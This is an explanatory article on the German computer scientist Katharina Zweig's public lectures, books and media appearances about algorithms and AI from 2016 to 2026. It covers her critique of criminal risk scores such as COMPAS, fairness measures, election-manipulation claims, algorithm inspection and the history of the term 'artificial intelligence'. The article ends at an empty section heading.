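# Katharina Zweig's public talks and media appearances on AI, 2016 to 2026

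## Who is Katharina Zweig, and where does she speak to the public about AI?

Katharina Anna Zweig (born 1976) is a German computer scientist and a professor at RPTU, the technical university of Kaiserslautern and Landau in south-west Germany. She is also one of Germany's best-known public explainers of artificial intelligence and algorithms, the step-by-step procedures computers use to solve problems. In 2016 she lectured on search engines, news feeds and software that scores people, and by 2025 her subject had become language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

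### From biochemistry to the meaning of a measure

Zweig earned degrees in biochemistry (1996 to 2001) and bioinformatics (1998 to 2006) at Tübingen. She worked on her doctorate there from 2003 to 2007, in a parallel computing group, according to her official CV, *Prof. Dr. Katharina Zweig*, from the Algorithm Accountability Lab. She then held a fellowship in Budapest, and from 2009 she led a junior research group in Heidelberg. In April 2012 she became a professor at Kaiserslautern.

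In those years Zweig worked in network analysis, which studies sets of points, such as people or proteins, and the links between them. A common task is to rank the points by importance. Researchers had invented about 60 measures for this, and she wanted to know why there were so many.

A small example shows the difficulty. In a network of eleven people, ten form two groups of five, and everybody in a group knows everybody else in it. The eleventh person, the go-between, knows one member of each group. The go-between ranks last by number of acquaintances, with two, while everyone else has at least four. Another standard measure, betweenness, counts how often a person lies on the shortest route between two others. The go-between ranks first on this measure, with all 25 pairs that span the two groups. The go-between's two acquaintances follow with 24 each, and the other eight people score zero.

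Both calculations are correct, and which one identifies the "important" person depends on what moves through the network. Counting shortest routes works well for a parcel, which somebody steers towards an address, but badly for influenza, which spreads along many contacts at once. The network researcher Steve Borgatti had made this point about flows in general, arguing that analysts can't interpret a measure of importance until they know the social process behind it. Zweig asked more broadly when analysts can use any given network measure to draw conclusions about the real world. She answered in a textbook, *Network Analysis Literacy*, and later worked with Mareike Bockholt to test the assumptions behind such measures against data on real flows.

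Credit scores for loan applicants raise the same problem as measures of importance in a network. The arithmetic can be flawless even when nothing justifies drawing a conclusion about a person from the number. Zweig's group extended its approach from networks to data science as a whole, and in 2017 it took the name Algorithm Accountability Lab. (The German Research Foundation's *Katharina Anna Zweig Wins 2019 Communicator Award* (2019) gives 2012 as the year she began heading a lab of that name, which is five years too early.) Algorithm accountability is the question of who must answer for what an algorithmic system does, and how anybody can check its results. The speaker page for the business event Digital X describes the same interest in lay terms, stating that she has studied for more than 20 years when to rely on computer results.

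The same concern led her to design a degree course, Socioinformatics, which treats software and the society that uses it as one system. It was accredited in 2013 and is still the only course of its kind in Germany. In a prize speech, *Laudatio auf die Preisträgerin Professorin Dr. Katharina A. Zweig* (2019), Julika Griem, a vice-president of the DFG, said the curriculum covers computing, the methods of social research, psychology, economic models, philosophy and law. Griem counted the course itself as science communication, since students pass on what they learn to their parents and, later, their children.

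### Four technical terms

An algorithm, in the strict sense, is a fixed sequence of steps that solves a defined problem by turning an input into an output. Zweig (2020) used car navigation as the example in slides from 28 April 2020. The input is a start, a destination and the roads with their lengths and traffic jams, and the output is the best route. She uses "mathematical problem" to mean the exact statement of the input and the properties the solution must have. Classical algorithms carry a quality guarantee, for example that the solution is optimal or at most three times worse than the optimum. The guarantee covers only the problem as stated, so a provably shortest route is still the wrong answer for a driver who wanted the scenic road.

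An algorithmic decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes or prepares decisions about people or cases by scoring or classifying them. In *Entseelte Entscheidungen* ("soulless decisions"), a talk in Fulda on 23 May 2018, Zweig (2018) distinguished systems that assign a score from those that sort people into classes. Her examples were car insurance and the Schufa, Germany's main credit bureau. The guarantee that comes with a classical algorithm doesn't apply here, because nobody can define in advance, as a mathematical property, who will repay a loan.

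In machine learning, a computer derives decision rules from example data instead of being given them. Developers supply past cases with known outcomes, a procedure adjusts a rule until it reproduces those outcomes reasonably well, and the software then applies the rule to new cases. Zweig (2017) introduced the idea in *Algorithmen'n Blues*, a set of slides from February 2017, with the example of a small boy, Sebastian, who is learning which food is hot. In July his rule is "everything that steams". By September it is only what comes straight from the stove, and later it is everything that steams unless somebody has blown on it. He corrects the rule whenever a mouthful is unexpectedly hot or cold. A computer has no such experience, so people must supply the feedback or decide which records to use instead.

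A language model is a machine-learning system trained on text to continue text. It computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, then the software picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the calculation. Developers usually turn the model into a chatbot by training it further on examples and ratings of good answers. Zweig's 2025 book is about how much the resulting system understands.

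### Talks and lectures

Zweig is on record as appearing twice at re:publica, the Berlin festival for digital society. On 4 May 2016 she gave the talk *Democracy in the Age of Algorithms*, which also presented the new watchdog group AlgorithmWatch. She and members of her team also ran a hands-on installation about discriminatory AI, very probably at the festival of 5 to 7 June 2023. The festival programme that lists it, *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz auf Augenhöhe*, is undated, but it also lists an exhibit that TRR 318, a research centre in Paderborn and Bielefeld, dated to the 2023 festival.

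Foundations, churches and media regulators supplied most of her documented audiences in the early years. The *Blues* slides carry a file name that points to the Protestant Church in Hesse and Nassau. Slides or texts also survive from these lectures by Zweig:

- *Informationsfreiheit vs. Filter Bubble* (10 March 2016), at the Forum Medienzukunft, with a state secretary in the audience. She began by wondering aloud whether an algorithm can be ethical or unethical at all.
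- *Algorithmen* (12 June 2016), on "relevance and risk", for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the foundation close to the Christian Democrats.
- *Medien und Meinungsbildung im Zeitalter der Algorithmen* (28 June 2016), on media and the forming of opinion, for the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia.
- *Medienpädagogik im Zeitalter der Algorithmen* (7 October 2016), for media educators at the Katholisch-Soziales Institut, a Catholic centre for adult education.
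- *Algorithm Accountability* (9 November 2016), at the university of applied sciences in Kiel, on how algorithms could become fairer.
- *Algorithmen und Teilhabe* (22 November 2016), on algorithms and participation, a lunch talk at the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private foundation.
- *Wenn Computer Meinung machen* (23 March 2017) ("when computers make opinion"), in a series apparently run by the Saarland media regulator. It opened with the charge that Google had favoured Hillary Clinton in its search suggestions.

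Several of these are versions of one lecture, adapted for each host. In Kiel and for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung she offered a "little ABC of computer science" and asked when algorithms, big data and "Cünstliche Intelligenz" endanger democracy. She spelled "Künstliche" with a C to complete the ABC. For the Bertelsmann audience she added the question of where the three enable participation and where they prevent it. By the Fulda talk she was asking about the danger to freedom and self-determination instead. She gave the regulator in North Rhine-Westphalia and the Catholic media educators a different opening, based on an old newspaper slogan about the clever head behind the page. Slides of this kind preserve the order of her argument and her examples, but seldom her spoken words.

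Fewer of Zweig's lectures are on record after 2018, until the arrival of language models. Sternwarte Zweibrücken's *The light and dark side of artificial intelligence* (2025) announced that she would speak in Zweibrücken on 13 October 2025, in a public series with a livestream. The talk had the same title as her new book. She also discussed whether machines are better decision-makers at a "citizens' university" in Heilbronn one mid-November. The organisers' account, TUM Campus Heilbronn's *Humans Still Call the Shots*, does not give the year.

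### Broadcasts, podcasts and books

Television and radio appearances are the least documented part of the record. When the DFG gave her its prize, it mentioned interviews in both but named no programmes. Neither her CV nor her speaking agency's biography, London Speaker Bureau's *Prof. Dr. Katharina Anna Zweig*, names any programmes or lists a TEDx talk. The Algorithm Accountability Lab's publication list includes at least one print appearance, a piece with Ina Karabasz in the business daily *Handelsblatt* on whether Google manipulates search results against Donald Trump.

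In 2025 Zweig gave a live interview at a podcast festival, which Beats & Bones published as *Wird KI den Menschen überflügeln, Katharina Zweig?* ("will AI outstrip humans?"). It covered the basics of algorithms and data, language models, the psyche and medicine. She was also the guest on episode 657 of Saatkorn, a podcast for recruiters. That episode covered the dangers of AI in hiring and whether the boom in language models is a bubble.

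Zweig sets out her views most fully in her three popular books. She published *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* ("an algorithm has no sense of tact") in 2019 to help people tell harmless algorithms from those that should worry them. It spent 11 weeks on the *Spiegel* bestseller list for paperback non-fiction. *Die KI war's!* ("the AI did it!", 2023) covers automated decisions that go wrong and how the people affected can fight them. *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* ("does the AI know that it knows nothing?") followed in autumn 2025, and *Handelsblatt* chose it as one of the year's ten most important business books, according to Sternwarte Zweibrücken.

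### Roles, interests and prizes

Zweig has been a professor, an activist, a government adviser and an entrepreneur, at times all at once. She co-founded AlgorithmWatch in May 2016 with a legal philosopher and two journalists, and was active in it until March 2018. The group's later publications are therefore not evidence of her opinions.

Ministries have consulted Zweig, who calls for AI regulation, for over a decade. She joined an advisory circle of the federal research ministry in 2014. From 2018 to 2020 she was an expert member of the Bundestag's inquiry commission on artificial intelligence, in which members of parliament and outside specialists prepare recommendations together. The state of Rhineland-Palatinate named her one of its two AI ambassadors in 2020.

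In February 2019 she founded the company Trusted AI with Winfried Zweig and Tobias Krafft, a co-author of many of her papers. According to Digital X, the firm helps clients develop and deploy trustworthy AI. She therefore has a commercial interest in the demand for careful checking of AI systems, which her lectures encourage, though her arguments for checking should still be judged on their evidence. The London Speaker Bureau's biography calls her Germany's best-known communicator of computer science, but the agency sells her lectures and so has a reason to promote her.

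The prizes are better evidence of her standing. In 2019 she received the Communicator Award, worth €50,000, which the DFG and the Stifterverband, an association that funds science, give for explaining research to the public. A jury of science journalists and communication specialists chose her from 40 applications and nominations. *Steinmeier presents awards on the Day of German Unity* (2025) reports that President Frank-Walter Steinmeier honoured 25 people with the Federal Order of Merit on 1 October 2025. Her agency's *Congratulations to Katharina Zweig on receiving the Federal Cross of Merit!* (2025) names Zweig among them. RPTU's *Awarding of the Federal Cross of Merit to Prof. Dr. Zweig* (2025) gives her department's reasons for the honour: the degree course, the books, and her part in bringing algorithmic responsibility into political debate. Juries of this kind judge how well and how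 widely someone communicates and do not check the claims.

Griem's 2019 speech also gives a reason not to see Zweig as an opponent of machines. Griem understood "soulless decision", a phrase Zweig often used, to also suggest the possibility of fairer judgements, though it sounds like a lament. Zweig had reminded audiences that African American civil rights organisations once asked for machines to make certain legal decisions, because tired juries make mistakes.

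## What did she warn about between 2016 and 2019?

Between 2016 and 2019 Zweig warned mainly about software that judges people, for example by deciding who gets a loan or predicting who will commit another crime. In *KI als Dichter und Richter?*, Zweig (2019) named two public fears about AI, that it will write poetry (*dichten*) and that it will sit in judgement (*richten*). Of the two, her lectures dealt almost entirely with judgement. They also discussed a fear that many of her hosts shared, that search engines and news feeds were swaying elections. She tested this fear and came to think it was exaggerated.

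### The talk at re:publica

Zweig began her talk of 4 May 2016 by explaining that algorithms solve mathematical problems and that one algorithm has many applications. She then asked whether algorithms might also create problems. Her example was predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them. On one slide, a little bird whispers that somebody is a criminal, and the person is arrested. On the next, an algorithm replaces the bird, and the message is that the person is "almost" a criminal. Unlike a tip-off about something a person has done, a forecast is based on what other people with similar records have done.

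If such an arrest is a mistake, it is hard to say whose mistake it was. Zweig drew the people involved as a "long chain of responsibility":

1. Researchers develop a method of analysis.
2. Computer scientists turn the method into working software.
3. Data scientists choose one of the many methods on offer.
4. Institutions and companies collect data.
5. Data scientists select which of those data to use.
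6. Data scientists interpret the result.
7. An institution or company decides what to do about it.

The decision then affects society. At this point in the diagram, Zweig wrote "algorithm accountability" and a row of question marks, because journalism, politics, the law or the companies themselves might do the checking. The researcher at the start of the chain can't know that a police force will one day use the method, and the police officer at the end seldom knows how it works. By March 2017 Zweig had added feedback from society into the system, and a step in which people make a social idea such as relevance measurable. The diagram is good for showing where errors can enter but less useful for settling liability, since it lists everybody involved without dividing the blame among them.

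Zweig's co-founders at AlgorithmWatch, which the talk presented, were Lorena Jaume-Palasí, Lorenz Matzat and Matthias Spielkamp. AlgorithmWatch (2016) announced its launch the same day. The text behind it, AlgorithmWatch's *The ADM Manifesto*, speaks of both enormous dangers and enormous promise, and makes five points:

- ADM is never neutral.
- Its creators are responsible for its results, and the designers are not its only creators.
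- People must be able to understand ADM, or they can't control it democratically.
- Democratic societies have a duty to make it understandable, through technology, regulation and oversight bodies.
- Society has to decide how much of its freedom it wants to hand over.

The manifesto's second point summarizes the chain of responsibility in one line. However, its definition of ADM is narrower than Zweig's because it covers only processes that end in an automatic action. This excludes her main example, the criminal risk score, because a judge still makes the decision.

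### Five ways to a wrong result

Zweig explained the first point in her March 2016 lecture, arguing that an algorithm can be ethical or unethical before anybody uses it. Most of her colleagues, she said, would instead compare it to a weapon, which is neither until somebody uses it. She described an algorithm as a set of instructions for behaviour that a person could in principle carry out by hand. She reasoned that it therefore contains the world view of the few people who wrote it, and that computers apply that view on a scale no official could match. If a public authority gave journalists documents in an order nobody could explain, she argued, people would certainly ask about the ethics of its rules. She thought they should ask the same about search engines.

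Ethics is only necessary where it is possible to act wrongly, so she listed five ways an algorithm can reach a wrong result. The simplest is a mistake in the design or programming. Probably the most common is that people read the software's answer to one question as the answer to another. Software that learns from badly chosen data will also give bad answers, even if the programming is flawless.

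More rarely, people and software together produce an effect that nobody planned. Zweig suspected that this had happened to Bettina Wulff, the wife of a former German president, who sued Google in 2012 because its search box completed her name with words from a false rumour. People who looked up the rumour made the suggestion more prominent, which led more people to look it up. Lastly, she warned that some decisions, such as the punishment in nearly all court cases, should not be left to an algorithm at all. This is a moral objection, so making the algorithm more accurate would not resolve it.

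### Why inspect algorithms instead of publishing them?

Zweig thought that requiring companies to publish their code would achieve little. Outsiders need great effort and countless tests to understand an algorithm without its developers' help, and even the developers may not fully understand a system that learns. She quoted Facebook's statement that it would better understand the effects of a change to its news feed after making it. Publishing the code would also damage the companies' legitimate interests and help people who want to cheat.

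Good evidence supports the last point. Google's founders described their ranking method, PageRank, in 1998. *Wie Gesellschaft algorithmischen Entscheidungen auf den Zahn fühlen kann* (Krafft and Zweig, 2018) describes how website owners soon set up networks of sites that linked to one another, hid popular search terms on their pages and bought links from reputable sites. The argument is weaker for courts, because a defendant who reads the code still can't change his age or his previous convictions.

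Zweig instead backed a proposal by the legal scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger for an Algorithmen-TÜV, an inspection body named after the associations that test German cars. She wrote in June 2016, in *Virtuelle öffentliche Räume* (Zweig, 2016), that it should be independent and non-profit, award a seal and, if possible, do its own research. She also wrote that it should inspect as few algorithms as possible, to avoid becoming another obstacle to innovation.

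She told the same audience that most algorithms are harmless. Product liability gives insurers and others an interest in correct software, and competitors can offer more neutral products. But competition doesn't protect a defendant, who can't choose another court with better software. She also wanted algorithms to come with a package insert like the one for medicines, stating what problem the algorithm "cures", what it assumes and what side effects it has.

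### Brisha and Vernon

Zweig's most detailed case was software that American courts use to estimate whether an offender will reoffend. In her 2018 Fulda lecture, she introduced two convicted offenders, Brisha and Vernon, and asked which of them would reoffend. Brisha had four juvenile penalties for minor offences. Vernon had committed two armed robberies and attempted a third. The software put Brisha in risk category 8 (high) and Vernon in category 3 (low). Vernon was the one who reoffended, committing a serious theft. The American newsroom ProPublica had published both cases in May 2016 in *Machine Bias*, its investigation of a program called COMPAS.

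A single pair like this is weak evidence, because any imperfect forecast will produce some. Zweig's better argument was about how developers measure quality. The software weights facts such as an offender's age at first arrest, previous convictions and criminal relatives so that known reoffenders rank as high as possible. The usual measure of quality is the share of all possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender in which the reoffender has the higher score. A program in Oregon got 72 of every 100 pairs right.

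But judges have to decide whether the person in front of them is dangerous, not which of two people will reoffend. Krafft and Zweig show how much these tasks differ with an example of 100 offenders, 10 of whom reoffend. The software ranks those ten 4th, 5th, 19th, 20th, 21st, 35th, 36th, 59th, 60th and 66th for risk. Of the 900 possible pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender, it ranks the reoffender higher in 630, or 70%. Yet if a court treats the ten people with the highest scores as high-risk, it will be right about only two of them.

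COMPAS had the same weakness. Its pairwise score was about 70%, but in the data released by ProPublica, Krafft and Zweig found that only around half of the people in the high-risk class had reoffended. For serious crimes such as assault and robbery, the share was 20%, which in their view hardly justifies the name "high-risk". The score still carries some information, since in the example 20% of the top ten reoffend, compared with about 9% of the other ninety.

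The problem grows as the group the software looks for gets smaller. In Fulda, Zweig cited SKYNET, an American intelligence programme for finding terrorist couriers. To catch half of the suspected terrorists, it would have flagged 4,400 innocent people. The person it ranked highest as a courier was an Al Jazeera journalist.

She also objected to applying such percentages to individuals. A 40% risk means that 40 of 100 people with similar data reoffended, so it describes the group rather than the person. Zweig called the use of such figures "algorithmische Sippenhaftung", or guilt by algorithmic kinship. But her objection also applies to human forecasts, because judges and psychologists draw on experience with similar people too.

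### Which kind of fairness?

ProPublica mainly accused COMPAS of racial bias, although the program did not use race as an input. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants rated medium or high risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended.

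Both sides had their figures right. In *Fairness und Qualität algorithmischer Entscheidungen* (2018), Zweig and Krafft explained that some fairness measures make sense individually but can't all hold at once. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The software finds 60% of the reoffenders in each group, and 60% of its high-risk labels are correct in each group. In group A it labels 50 people high-risk, 20 of them wrongly, which is 40% of the 50 who never reoffend. In group B it labels 20 people high-risk, 8 of them wrongly, which is 10% of the 80 who never reoffend. A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, but someone who never reoffends is four times as likely to get one in group A as in group B.

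Better programming won't remove this conflict as long as the groups reoffend at different rates and the forecasts are imperfect. Choosing between the measures is a value judgement about what is fair, which measurement alone can't settle. So is deciding how to balance the risk of jailing people needlessly against the risk of releasing people who reoffend, a question that TU Kaiserslautern's *Cebit 2017* (2017) put to visitors at a trade fair. The argument over COMPAS was still going on when Räz reviewed it for German readers in *COMPAS* (2022).

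None of this shows that judges do better on their own. In Fulda, Zweig cited a study in which judges deciding on early release made fewer risky decisions the longer they had gone without a break. The American Civil Liberties Union called for data-based risk scores in 2011 but opposed them by 2019, according to Krafft (2019) in *Was kann „Künstliche Intelligenz“ (KI)*. Zweig concluded that software may assess people if it decides clearly better than humans do, after a careful weighing of costs and benefits, and if people check the rules it has found. Her figures don't show whether COMPAS meets that test, because they compare the software with a perfect forecast rather than with judges who had the same cases.

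She also worried about how courts would use even a good score. A judge who makes a mistake by overruling the software faces more blame than one who makes a mistake by following it, and a person in prison has no chance to prove a forecast of reoffending false.

### Did algorithms decide elections?

In her March 2016 lecture Zweig had cited the researchers Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who found that the order of search results strongly influences people. A year later, after Donald Trump's victory, Zweig (2017), in *Algorithmen und ihr Einfluss auf Wahlen*, checked this and several other claims about the American election:

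- **Google hid unflattering search suggestions about Hillary Clinton.** Zweig found that negative suggestions were hard to get for Trump too. She ran her search on 29 March 2017, however, nearly five months after the vote, so it can't show what Americans saw during the campaign.
- **Google favoured Democrats.** One study had counted 7 positive results in the top ten for Democratic candidates and 5.9 for Republicans. But there were only three Democrats, and without Bernie Sanders the gap disappeared.
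- **Facebook trapped voters in filter bubbles.** She found evidence on both sides. One study linked heavy use of social media to polarisation among people without the *Abitur*, the German school-leaving exam for university entrance. Another found that Germans used very varied media and that social media had little influence on their opinions.
- **Facebook's "I voted" button moved votes.** An experiment suggested about 60,000 extra votes. Outsiders couldn't check whether Facebook showed the button to both parties' supporters equally.

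She thought deliberate manipulation by the companies was technically possible but unlikely, because she saw no solid evidence of it and no sensible motive for it, and because a leak would be ruinous. She considered manipulation by outsiders, for instance with fake accounts, highly likely.

Zweig most thoroughly checked research she had cited herself. Epstein and Robertson had reported that biased rankings could shift 20% or more of undecided voters, and Epstein later spoke of 80% in some groups. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig traced these numbers to an odd measure. In the first experiment, one group of 34 people saw results favouring candidate A, and A's support rose from 8 to 22. Another group of 34 saw results favouring candidate B, and B's support rose from 23 to 24. The researchers added the two gains and divided by the total number of original supporters, which gives 15/31, or 48%.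 But a real manipulator would favour only one candidate, and with three candidates the measure can exceed 100%.

The most realistic experiment took place in India before a real election. The favoured candidates gained 29 of 709, 16 of 688 and 32 of 753 participants, or about 2% to 4%. The 20% came from leaving out people who had moved away from the favoured candidate, and the 80% from searching many subgroups for the largest effect. Zweig still considered 2% to 4% important in close American elections, but less worrying in European countries with several parties. This range is also uncertain because the Indian experiment had no control group to show how many people would have changed their minds anyway.

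### The data donation

For the German election of September 2017, Zweig's group and AlgorithmWatch measured how much Google tailors its results to the user. They wanted to test the activist Eli Pariser's theory that personalised selection locks people into separate worlds of information. Six state media regulators paid for the project, and *Spiegel Online* helped recruit volunteers.

*What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig, 2019) describes how volunteers installed a browser plug-in that searched Google and Google News for seven parties and nine politicians up to six times a day and sent in the first page of results. The plug-in was installed 4,384 times. A fault in the plug-in's first Firefox version gave all its users the same identity, so the researchers discarded 34% of the links from Google searches. Further cleaning removed 19% of the remaining records, which left 1,759 users and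 315,197 lists of results from the five weeks before the vote.

The researchers compared every pair of users' lists from the same moment and subtracted the number of shared links from the average list length. Personalisation could account for at most the remainder, since links can also differ for other reasons. Lists averaged about nine links.

| Search term | All users | German-language results | Berlin, without regional links |
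|---|---|---|---|
| Angela Merkel | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Katrin Göring-Eckardt | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| AfD | 2.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| CDU | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| CSU | 4.4 | 3.7 | 2.0 |

Much of the variation came from location. A user in Berlin saw the Berlin branch of a party, and one in Munich saw the Munich branch. Taking out regional links also shortened the lists, so the last column makes the drop look somewhat larger than it was. The shared links were mostly in a similar order, but users often had different links at a given position. In searches for parties, two users' first links differed 11% of the time and their tenth links 89% of the time.

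Krafft and colleagues concluded that there was too little personalisation for filter bubbles to arise, and their summary said they could "prove" this. That claim is too strong for the evidence. The volunteers selected themselves, and the researchers only assumed that a representative sample would give much the same result. They left out the news stories that Google often shows above the ordinary results, because not every list had them. They also counted links without examining the political views behind them. *A Brief History of AlgorithmWatch and Its Fight for Algorithmic Accountability* (Bruns, 2025) summarises a 2025 keynote in which Spielkamp added that real users might not search with such generic terms.

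Later research supports the conclusion about bubbles better than the one about personalisation. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (Matter, Hodler and Ladwig, 2022) compared results from the same daily queries for users with different political leanings and realistic search histories, and found substantial differences. Google favoured local news and sites the user had already visited, but in general it did not favour sites that shared the user's ideology.

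### What became of the Algorithmen-TÜV?

In March 2017 Zweig imagined a team of experts, similar to auditors, who would check code and approve or reject it. About a year later, she proposed a more graduated scheme in a handout from TU Kaiserslautern. It covers only systems that learn from data and decide about people, and grades them by how much total harm their errors could do and how easily people can switch to another system. At the lowest level, it is enough to investigate when somebody raises a suspicion. The next level requires constant monitoring, and the one after that requires experts to review the design. Above that, only systems whose decisions people can trace are acceptable, and at the highest level no ADM system should be used. The scheme also corrects the weakness in her earlier trust in competition, because it treats people who can't switch as needing more protection.

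The EU's AI Act of 2024 also grades systems by risk. Its high-risk list includes software that checks creditworthiness, sorts job applicants or helps the police assess whether somebody will reoffend. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. They must also supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks, similar to Zweig's package insert. The Act bans using profiling or personality traits alone to predict that a person will commit a crime.

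The EU's AI Act did not create the independent inspection she had asked for. For most uses on its high-risk list, including credit, hiring and policing, the provider certifies that the system complies, and no outside examiner has to check it before it goes on sale. National authorities can investigate afterwards and, under certain conditions, demand the source code. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

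## How does she explain AI to people without technical training?

Zweig gave most of these warnings to people who had never written a program, so she spent much of each talk explaining how the software works. She broke a system into a few parts and pointed out where a person has to make a decision. In the foreword to her first popular book, *Ein Algorithmus hat kein Taktgefühl* (2019), she told readers that she wanted above all to empower them and to take away their feeling of having lost control.

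### The little ABC of computer science

In her talks, Zweig explains AI with an ABC: A stands for algorithm, B for big data and C for "Cünstliche Intelligenz", a misspelling of "Künstliche Intelligenz" (artificial intelligence). The ABC takes up the middle part of her 2019 book, where C stands for "Computerintelligenz" instead.

Zweig introduces algorithms with car navigation, using it to show the difference between a problem and the method of solving it. "Find the shortest route" defines what counts as a solution but not how to find one. Navigation is a benign example, though, because the driver chooses the destination and notices if the car ends up somewhere else. When a bank scores a loan applicant, the bank chooses the goal, and the applicant usually can't tell whether the score was right.

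At the Bertelsmann Stiftung in November 2016, Zweig added a second example, sorting a shelf of books. One way is to pick up one book at a time and insert it in the right place. Another is to put all the books on the shelf in any order, then go along it repeatedly, swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order, until no swaps are needed. Both methods produce the same order, and both can sort anything, provided somebody supplies a rule for which of two items comes first. But neither can establish that the first item is the most relevant news story or the most important friend, which is an interpretation people add. Zweig calls the step from an everyday question to a mathematical problem "modelling", and she wants her audience to look for mistakes in that step.

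She defines big data as plentiful data used for a purpose other than the original one. Single records are therefore probably faulty, but large numbers of them still reveal patterns because people behave much alike. This definition fits website clicks better than her main example, the criminal risk score COMPAS, which draws partly on a questionnaire designed for risk scoring.

For C, she calls the rule that a learning procedure derives from past cases an "intermediate structure". To rank a news feed, for example, the procedure tries different weights for each item's features, checks how near the top the items people clicked on would have appeared, and keeps the weights that place those items highest.

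The intermediate structure is the most useful idea in the ABC because without it, "algorithm" means both the training procedure people wrote and the decision rule that training produces without anyone writing it. In the same talk, Zweig called algorithms "frozen" instructions devised by people, which fits only the training procedure. A listener who misses the difference may think a programmer wrote a rule against women, when the software more probably picked up the pattern from past records.

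She also offered a "Zweig's rule": people use AI where no simple rules exist, because we would already know them if they did. Her own book gives a reason to doubt this, since it reports that laypeople can predict reoffending about as well as the COMPAS software does. A complicated product may therefore do no better than a rule of thumb.

### The marble run and the boy at the table

At the CeBIT trade fair in March 2017, Zweig's team exhibited a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines either the next question or the final decision. TU Kaiserslautern reported that she compared it to a marble run, where each switch sends the marble one way or the other. Visitors could see from this that the software doesn't deliberate or make exceptions, and that two applicants who give the same answers get the same result.

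Comparing a decision tree to a marble run doesn't explain where the switches come from. In machine learning, a procedure uses the data to choose the question and threshold for each switch, and most of the problems Zweig discusses in her lectures begin at this step. The comparison also applies only to decision trees. A neural network passes numbers through many layers of weighted connections, so it has no single switch that a visitor could point to and question.

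Zweig explains learning through the story of Sebastian, who learns which food is hot by tasting it. In *Über Kontrolle und Gestaltbarkeit künstlicher Intelligenz*, she described simple learning as repeating a behaviour in the same situation, and generalised learning as choosing the right behaviour in the same *kind* of situation. Sebastian needs feedback, many examples, a way to generalise and a structure to store what he has learned, which is his neurons and their connections. A computer also needs a storage structure, such as a tree, a formula or a neural network, and ideally feedback.

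Sebastian finds out both when he was too bold and when he was too cautious, but a bank only finds out when a borrower fails to repay, never that a rejected applicant would have repaid. Sebastian's question also has a physical answer, whereas people have to decide what counts as a "successful employee" before any software can identify one.

Comparing a machine to a child also risks encouraging anthropomorphism, the habit of describing a machine as if it had human traits. Zweig has encouraged this herself in her 2019 book, where she asks readers to be nice to KAI, a cartoon AI companion who is "a bit naive". She is more careful in *Weiß die KI, dass sie nichts weiß?* (2025), where she puts a tilde, the scientists' sign for "approximately", before verbs whose subject is a machine, so that a chatbot "~understands" or "~summarises". The tilde reminds readers that the machine's activity differs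 from the human one, but doesn't show how much or in what respect.

### The audience as a learning machine

In *Fragen und Lösungen zur ethischen Digitalisierung*, a talk for a council on digital development, Zweig (2019) told her listeners that they were her "support vector machine", a method that draws a boundary between two groups of data points. She plotted criminals and innocent citizens by their levels of two invented substances, "Sanftosan" and "Kriminolin". The listeners had to draw the line between the two groups and then judge a Frau Müller, whose levels were 5.5 for Sanftosan and 4.0 for Kriminolin.

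Every possible line put somebody on the wrong side. If both kinds of error count as equally bad, several lines are equally good, although they may put Frau Müller on different sides. If one kind of error counts as worse, the best line moves. Zweig concluded that society has to decide what an AI system should optimise. She also pointed out that some of the "innocent" might be uncaught fraudsters, and some of the "criminals" might be innocent people in prison. Such mistakes in the data also move the line.

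Two months later, in slides on the role of works councils, Zweig used the same chart for job applicants, with years of experience on one axis and years out of work on the other. An employer that must avoid hiring weak staff needs a different dividing line from one that must avoid overlooking good applicants, and no programmer can work out from the data which employer is right.

This is probably her best device, because the audience learns that the task involves a value judgement by having to make one. But it makes the task look easier to inspect than it is. A chart with two axes fits on a slide, while a real system may use dozens of facts, too many to plot. A line that separates past cases well may also do badly on new ones.

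### Did "artificial intelligence" begin as an advertising term?

Zweig prefers the term "machine learning" to "AI". According to the podcast producer marbet, she said the name AI arose in the 1950s, when a group of scientists applied for funding. They believed computers would soon understand everything people understand, and they found the term "quite sexy". In a chapter title of her 2025 book, she calls AI a dazzling promise from the 1950s.

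On 31 August 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 to fund a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College (*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*).

John McCarthy later confirmed that he had wanted a bold name for the summer project. His co-applicant Claude Shannon had insisted on a modest title for an earlier collection of papers, and McCarthy had found many of the contributions pedestrian. McCarthy (1987) wrote in *The Dartmouth Conference* that this time he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast". The computer scientist Jana Koehler, who shared a panel with McCarthy in 1996, recalled in *Zum Begriff der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2021) that he said the alternative had been "complex computer applications". According to Koehler, he also said that they were young and wanted an exciting name, and that perhaps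 he should not have proposed it.

Cyborg Anthropology's *History of the Term AI* quotes McCarthy as giving another motive, which had little to do with funders: he wanted to avoid being associated with cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, and with its founder, Norbert Wiener. All these statements date from long after the event, and McCarthy's memory was not exact, since he recalled asking for $15,000.

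Zweig is therefore right about the setting and largely right about the name, but she exaggerates what the applicants believed. In their 1955 proposal, McCarthy and colleagues conjectured that a machine could "in principle" simulate every feature of intelligence. For the summer, they hoped to make a significant advance on at least one of several problems, including language, networks of artificial neurons and machines that improve themselves. Nathaniel Rochester, one of the applicants, wrote that he didn't know how many "years or generations" it would take to program originality. The story is a good warning against reading too much into the word "intelligence", but it is not evidence about what present systems can do, which has to be tested.

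### Hiding discrimination in a decision tree

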